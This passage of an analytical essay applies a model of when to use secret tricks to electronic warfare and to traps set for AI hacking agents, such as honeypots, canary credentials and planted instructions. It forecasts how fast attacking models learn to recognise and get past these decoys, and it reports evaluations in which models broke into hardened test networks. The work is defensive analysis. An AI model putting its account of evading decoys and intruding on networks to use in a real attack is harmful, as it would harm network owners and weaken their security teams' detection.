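Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. S is 0.2, so the other side usually learns the trick from a single use. The table compares a trick that is likely to stay usable while unused with one that isn't.

| Use the trick when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 4.27 | **4.27** |
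| 2 | 4.57 | 4.22 |
| 3 | **4.69** | 3.95 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 2.70 | 1.49 |

When P is 0.8, it is best to wait for stakes of 3 or more before using the trick. When P is 0.4, it is best to use it at once, though this does only about 1 percent better than waiting for stakes of 2 or more. Waiting too long loses more value than acting slightly too soon. Waiting for stakes of 6 loses more than 40 percent of the value when P is 0.8 and 65 percent when P is 0.4.

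The threshold comes from a simple comparison. Using the trick now is worth s + wSV and saving it is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.6 × 4.69, or about 2.5, when P is 0.8, and about 0.8 when P is 0.4. The case for waiting depends on the gap between P and S. If a trick wears out as fast unused as it does in use, the gap is zero and there is never a reason to save it.

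For AI, P depends on how often attackers change models. If they move to a new model three times a year, and each move has a 25 percent chance of defeating a trap, a trap left unused has a 42 percent chance of still working at the end of the year. If they move once a year, and that move has a 20 percent chance of defeating the trap, the chance that it still works is 80 percent.

Military tricks can stop working in the same way. In the summer of 1943, a British fighter squadron used a receiver called Serrate to home in on the radar of German night fighters. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) reports 1,180 contacts in 233 sorties over about three months. The Germans then switched, for other reasons, to the SN-2 radar, which used a different frequency, and the squadron had seven contacts in July 1944.

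Stakes in war also vary more than the rolls of a die, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six values with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The best policy is then to wait for stakes of at least 16 when P is 0.8, and at least 4 when P is 0.4. In the first case, there is a 29 percent chance that the trick stops working before its owner uses it.

Window fits this model with one added term. Using it risked giving the enemy a weapon, and if the loss from that is C, the rule becomes s ≥ C + w(P − S)V. C fell for Britain as the German bomber force moved east, but rose for Germany as the Allied raids grew, which gave the Germans more reason to keep waiting.

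Axelrod and Iliev tested their model on four cases, and in three of them the owner acted roughly as it predicts. They judged the fourth, China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan, a mistake. Importing countries responded by investing in production elsewhere, and China could have kept its leverage for years. These cases are weak support because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew each outcome. A post on the University of Kent's blog objects that the model asks its user to guess some probabilities and measure things nobody can measure. That is a good reason to distrust the model's exact results, but the rule about the gap between P and S needs only a rough idea of which is larger and by how much.

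### Reserve modes and published traps

Armed forces already reserve some radar and jammer settings, such as frequencies and pulse patterns, for war. They do not transmit in these wartime reserve modes during peacetime, so that other countries cannot record them. In a radar, such a mode is a counter-adaptation prepared in advance for jammers that have never been exposed to it.

Axelrod and Iliev's three reasons for patience all apply here. A signal that nobody has transmitted is hard to learn about, so persistence is high. The enemy can record it the first time it is used, so stealth is low. And a major war matters far more than any peacetime incident. In 1973, the SA-6 missile's unfamiliar frequencies made Israeli jammers useless, which gives some idea of the benefit.

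Waiting has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Crews cannot practice openly with a reserve mode, and its designers cannot find out whether it works against the enemy's real equipment. The owner can also lose the ability to use it. Kuehl describes how the US Air Force scrapped or sold most of its electronic warfare equipment after 1945 and lost much of its expertise when the specialists went home. The benefit of waiting is smaller still if the enemy has equipment that measures an unfamiliar signal and tunes a jammer to match, as Israel did in 1982, because the surprise ends sooner.

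Traps for hacking agents are mostly better used right away than saved. New models may defeat them whether or not anyone has used them, so their persistence is low. The stakes are also steadier for an ordinary company, which faces much the same kind of intruder all year. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when stakes are constant, it is best to use a resource as soon as possible and for as long as it lasts. A power grid operator has more reason to hold some traps back, because one wartime attack could matter more than years of attempted theft.

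Publishing a trap has nearly the same effect as using it against every attacker at once. A defender gains little by keeping a published trap in reserve, because attackers can read about it. But publication also lets other defenders adopt the trap and researchers test it. Wang and colleagues ran such tests and found that 13 planted traps no longer worked. A defender can get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by using a published idea with private details. Canary credentials are well known in computer security, for example, but knowing about them doesn't reveal which password in a particular network is fake.

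### How AI contests differ from electronic warfare

The most obvious difference with AI is that many attackers share a few models. The British had to examine a captured receiver to correct their X-Gerät jammer, but a network defender can rent or download the model an attacker is using and test traps on it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that intruders are combining shared hacking frameworks, chiefly ARTEX, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

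When many intruders use the same model, a trap that works on it works on all of them, until the developer retrains the model and the trap fails against all of them at once. The German night-fighter force, by contrast, had to fit its new radar one aircraft at a time, and Bomber Command's losses rose over months. Shared models probably help defenders on balance as long as they keep testing their traps, but a defender who installs a trap and forgets about it may get no warning that it has stopped working.

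Models may also learn about traps from the papers that describe them, as Tracebit expects will happen with its own research. The best evidence suggests that this happens slowly. Rouxii's models missed most honeypots until their instructions listed the signs, although some of the published research behind the list was probably in their training data. A model that read about a trap in training won't necessarily think of it at the right moment. An attacker can supply that knowledge immediately by adding a few paragraphs to the instructions or letting the agent search the web. Publication therefore shortens the life of traps, but mostly through attackers who read the papers.

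The largest difference may be that software can do the adapting itself. If attackers need L days to learn the signs of a new decoy and the defender redesigns it every R days, the decoy goes unrecognized for L/R of the time, or all of the time if L is longer than R.

| Attackers learn the signs in | Defender redesigns every | Share of time unrecognized |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90 days | 16% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 100% |
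| 1 day | 7 days | 14% |
| 1 day | during each attack | 100% |

Automation gives an advantage to the side that uses more of it. In Salman and Bicakci's simulated year of CAPTCHA changes, the solver retrained itself every month without human help. On the defending side, AgentSnare writes new decoys during the attack. An attacker also has to find out that it was fooled before it can learn from the mistake. Most of the agents that AgentSnare trapped believed they had succeeded, so their operator would have had little reason to correct them until somebody checked the stolen data. A Wild Weasel crew, by contrast, could usually see whether a missile had followed them.

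A network's owner also controls far more of what the observer perceives than a bomber crew did. The crew could add echoes to a radar screen, but could not remove the coastline or decide what the radar operators heard on the telephone. A defender can write every file, message and error that an intruder reads on a fake machine. This favors the defender more clearly than any of the other differences. Test results support this, since complete fake environments did much better than planted text against the same agents.

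The control has limits. The real network still has to work for employees and for the company's own AI agents, which can set off traps by accident. Many owners also know little about what is on their networks. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses that intruders are exploiting with these frameworks is new, which suggests many victims had not made routine fixes, let alone built a convincing fake.

Old equipment matters less in AI than in air defense. Old radars like the SA-2's stayed in service for decades because replacing them was expensive, whereas an attacker can switch models by changing one line in a settings file. But the best models cost more and their developers watch for misuse, so many intruders use open models, which anyone can download. In 2025, open models trailed the leading ones at hacking by six to ten months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower gap in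 tests of models up to February 2026. A trap that no longer works on the best models may still work against ordinary criminals for some months. A downloaded model also never changes, so a trap that works on it will keep working until its users switch to another model.

### How fast attacking agents are improving

Predictions about traps depend on how quickly attackers improve, and in 2026 attackers improved faster than the people measuring them expected. AISI tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

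AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models had broken in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never broke in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 at $429. AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to remain a challenge for some time.

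The models had an advantage because a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a separate test is consistent with that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in one set, against 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top tier.

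AISI also measures progress by the length of the security tasks that models can finish, based on the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

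Zero Energy had no security team watching it, so an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. The result therefore provides little direct evidence about decoys, but it does show that a leading model can defeat a carefully hardened network that nobody is watching. Hardening still slowed the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, whereas agents in Tracebit's less protected cloud account needed about 14 minutes to become administrators. An alarm early in a five-hour attack gives people time to respond, but only software can respond fast enough in a 14-minute attack.

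### Predictions for computer networks

The forecasts below are for the end of 2027, and each could prove wrong.

| Defense | Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims and stray instructions planted in files and web pages | almost no effect on leading models, and little on open ones | planted text alone stops a quarter of break-ins by models released in 2027 |
| Copies of well-known honeypots | common attack frameworks recognize most of them | those frameworks still break into them as often as into real machines |
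| Fake machines that grow during the attack | still waste much of an agent's effort, but rarely stop one that can start again | a leading model with many attempts and no time limit never reaches the real target |
| Canary credentials where an intruder needs a password | still raise an alarm in most successful intrusions, but later | a leading model finishes most of its intrusions without touching one |

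The first two defenses rely on repairable flaws. Checking a claim about a server or reading a list of honeypot signs takes an agent almost no effort, so these traps should lose effectiveness within months of the release of a capable model or a better set of instructions. Fake security reports like Tracebit's may last somewhat longer, because an agent that tests a suspected canary risks exposing itself. But they will probably lose effectiveness too, since Astra already got past Tracebit's whole set of traps in most runs.

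Refusal traps are the hardest to forecast because how long they last depends on the capability gap between open and commercial models. If open models keep closing the gap, more attackers will be able to use a model without safeguards while giving up little capability. AISI cautions that its measurement of the gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by models such as Mythos Preview.

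A canary credential should last longest because an intruder often has to try a password to learn whether it works. The warning time it gives, typically eight minutes in Tracebit's June tests, will probably shrink. If newer agents are more careful about which credentials they touch and also work faster, it may fall to seconds, and a canary that only emails the security team will be of little use.

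Officials disagree about which side gains from faster updating. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he argues that automated defenses will struggle to keep up because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can fail with little consequence, but a company whose software cuts off the wrong account may stop its own business.

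Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also expects more attacks, but he sees more benefit for defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him saying AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, argues that organizations that prepare early can keep an advantage over attackers.

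Chismon is probably right about most organizations over the next year or two. In September, attacks had not risen to match the surge in software fixes, but by November 24 the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, mostly through old weaknesses. Horne and AISI are more likely to be right about the minority of organizations that repair weaknesses quickly, create decoys automatically and let software act on the alarms. If so, the gap between well-run and badly run networks will widen, as NCSC forecasters predicted for 2027. This forecast would be wrong if organizations with automated defenses suffered successful intrusions as often as similar ones without them.

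Faster repairs should also change how attackers behave. A secret flaw in widely used software becomes less likely to stay secret, so its persistence falls. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this lowers the threshold for using the flaw, and attackers should use their stored flaws sooner and on less important targets. If states still have large stocks of working secret flaws several years from now, the effect is weaker than the model predicts.

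### Predictions for armed forces

Tires, painted stripes and printed patterns should lose most of their effect within a few months of the enemy noticing them, if the enemy can update its software. Retraining a detector is faster than repainting a fleet, which gives the observer the advantage. A trial would count against this forecast if a pattern already in use for a year still hid a third of vehicles from current software.

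Jamming should keep a large effect even after attackers adapt. Drone makers on both sides in Ukraine will keep changing frequencies within weeks, and the jammers will keep following them. Because of jamming, drones will still have to carry fiber, cameras and extra software. This forecast would be wrong if a new radio made jamming pointless and both armies went back to plain radio drones for most attacks. Faster updating favors the jammer against sealed weapons such as guided shells, but it doesn't clearly favor the jammer or the drone maker, because each side can change its radios cheaply.

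Reserve modes will probably still surprise an enemy on the first day of a major war, but give a shorter advantage than in the past. A well-equipped enemy can record the new signal at once and may be able to send new settings to its jammers within days or weeks. An enemy that has to wait for new hardware could remain vulnerable for years, as Israel would have been if the 1973 war had continued. Owners of reserve modes should therefore plan to gain something important in the first days. A mode that stayed effective for half a year against an enemy with modern, reprogrammable jammers would show that secrecy can still give a longer advantage than this.

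Analysts disagree most about decoys. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect a combination of sensors to defeat most attempts to fool machine vision. Axelrod's 1979 argument suggests the opposite, because an army that trusts its sensors more gives a deceiver more to exploit. They disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of deception, since extra sensors help more against printed patterns than against decoys. Cheap interceptors will probably make decoy drones unprofitable sooner than better recognition does. If Ukraine or Russia stopped sending decoys because software had learned to ignore them, while interceptors were still expensive, that would support Zhang and colleagues' view.
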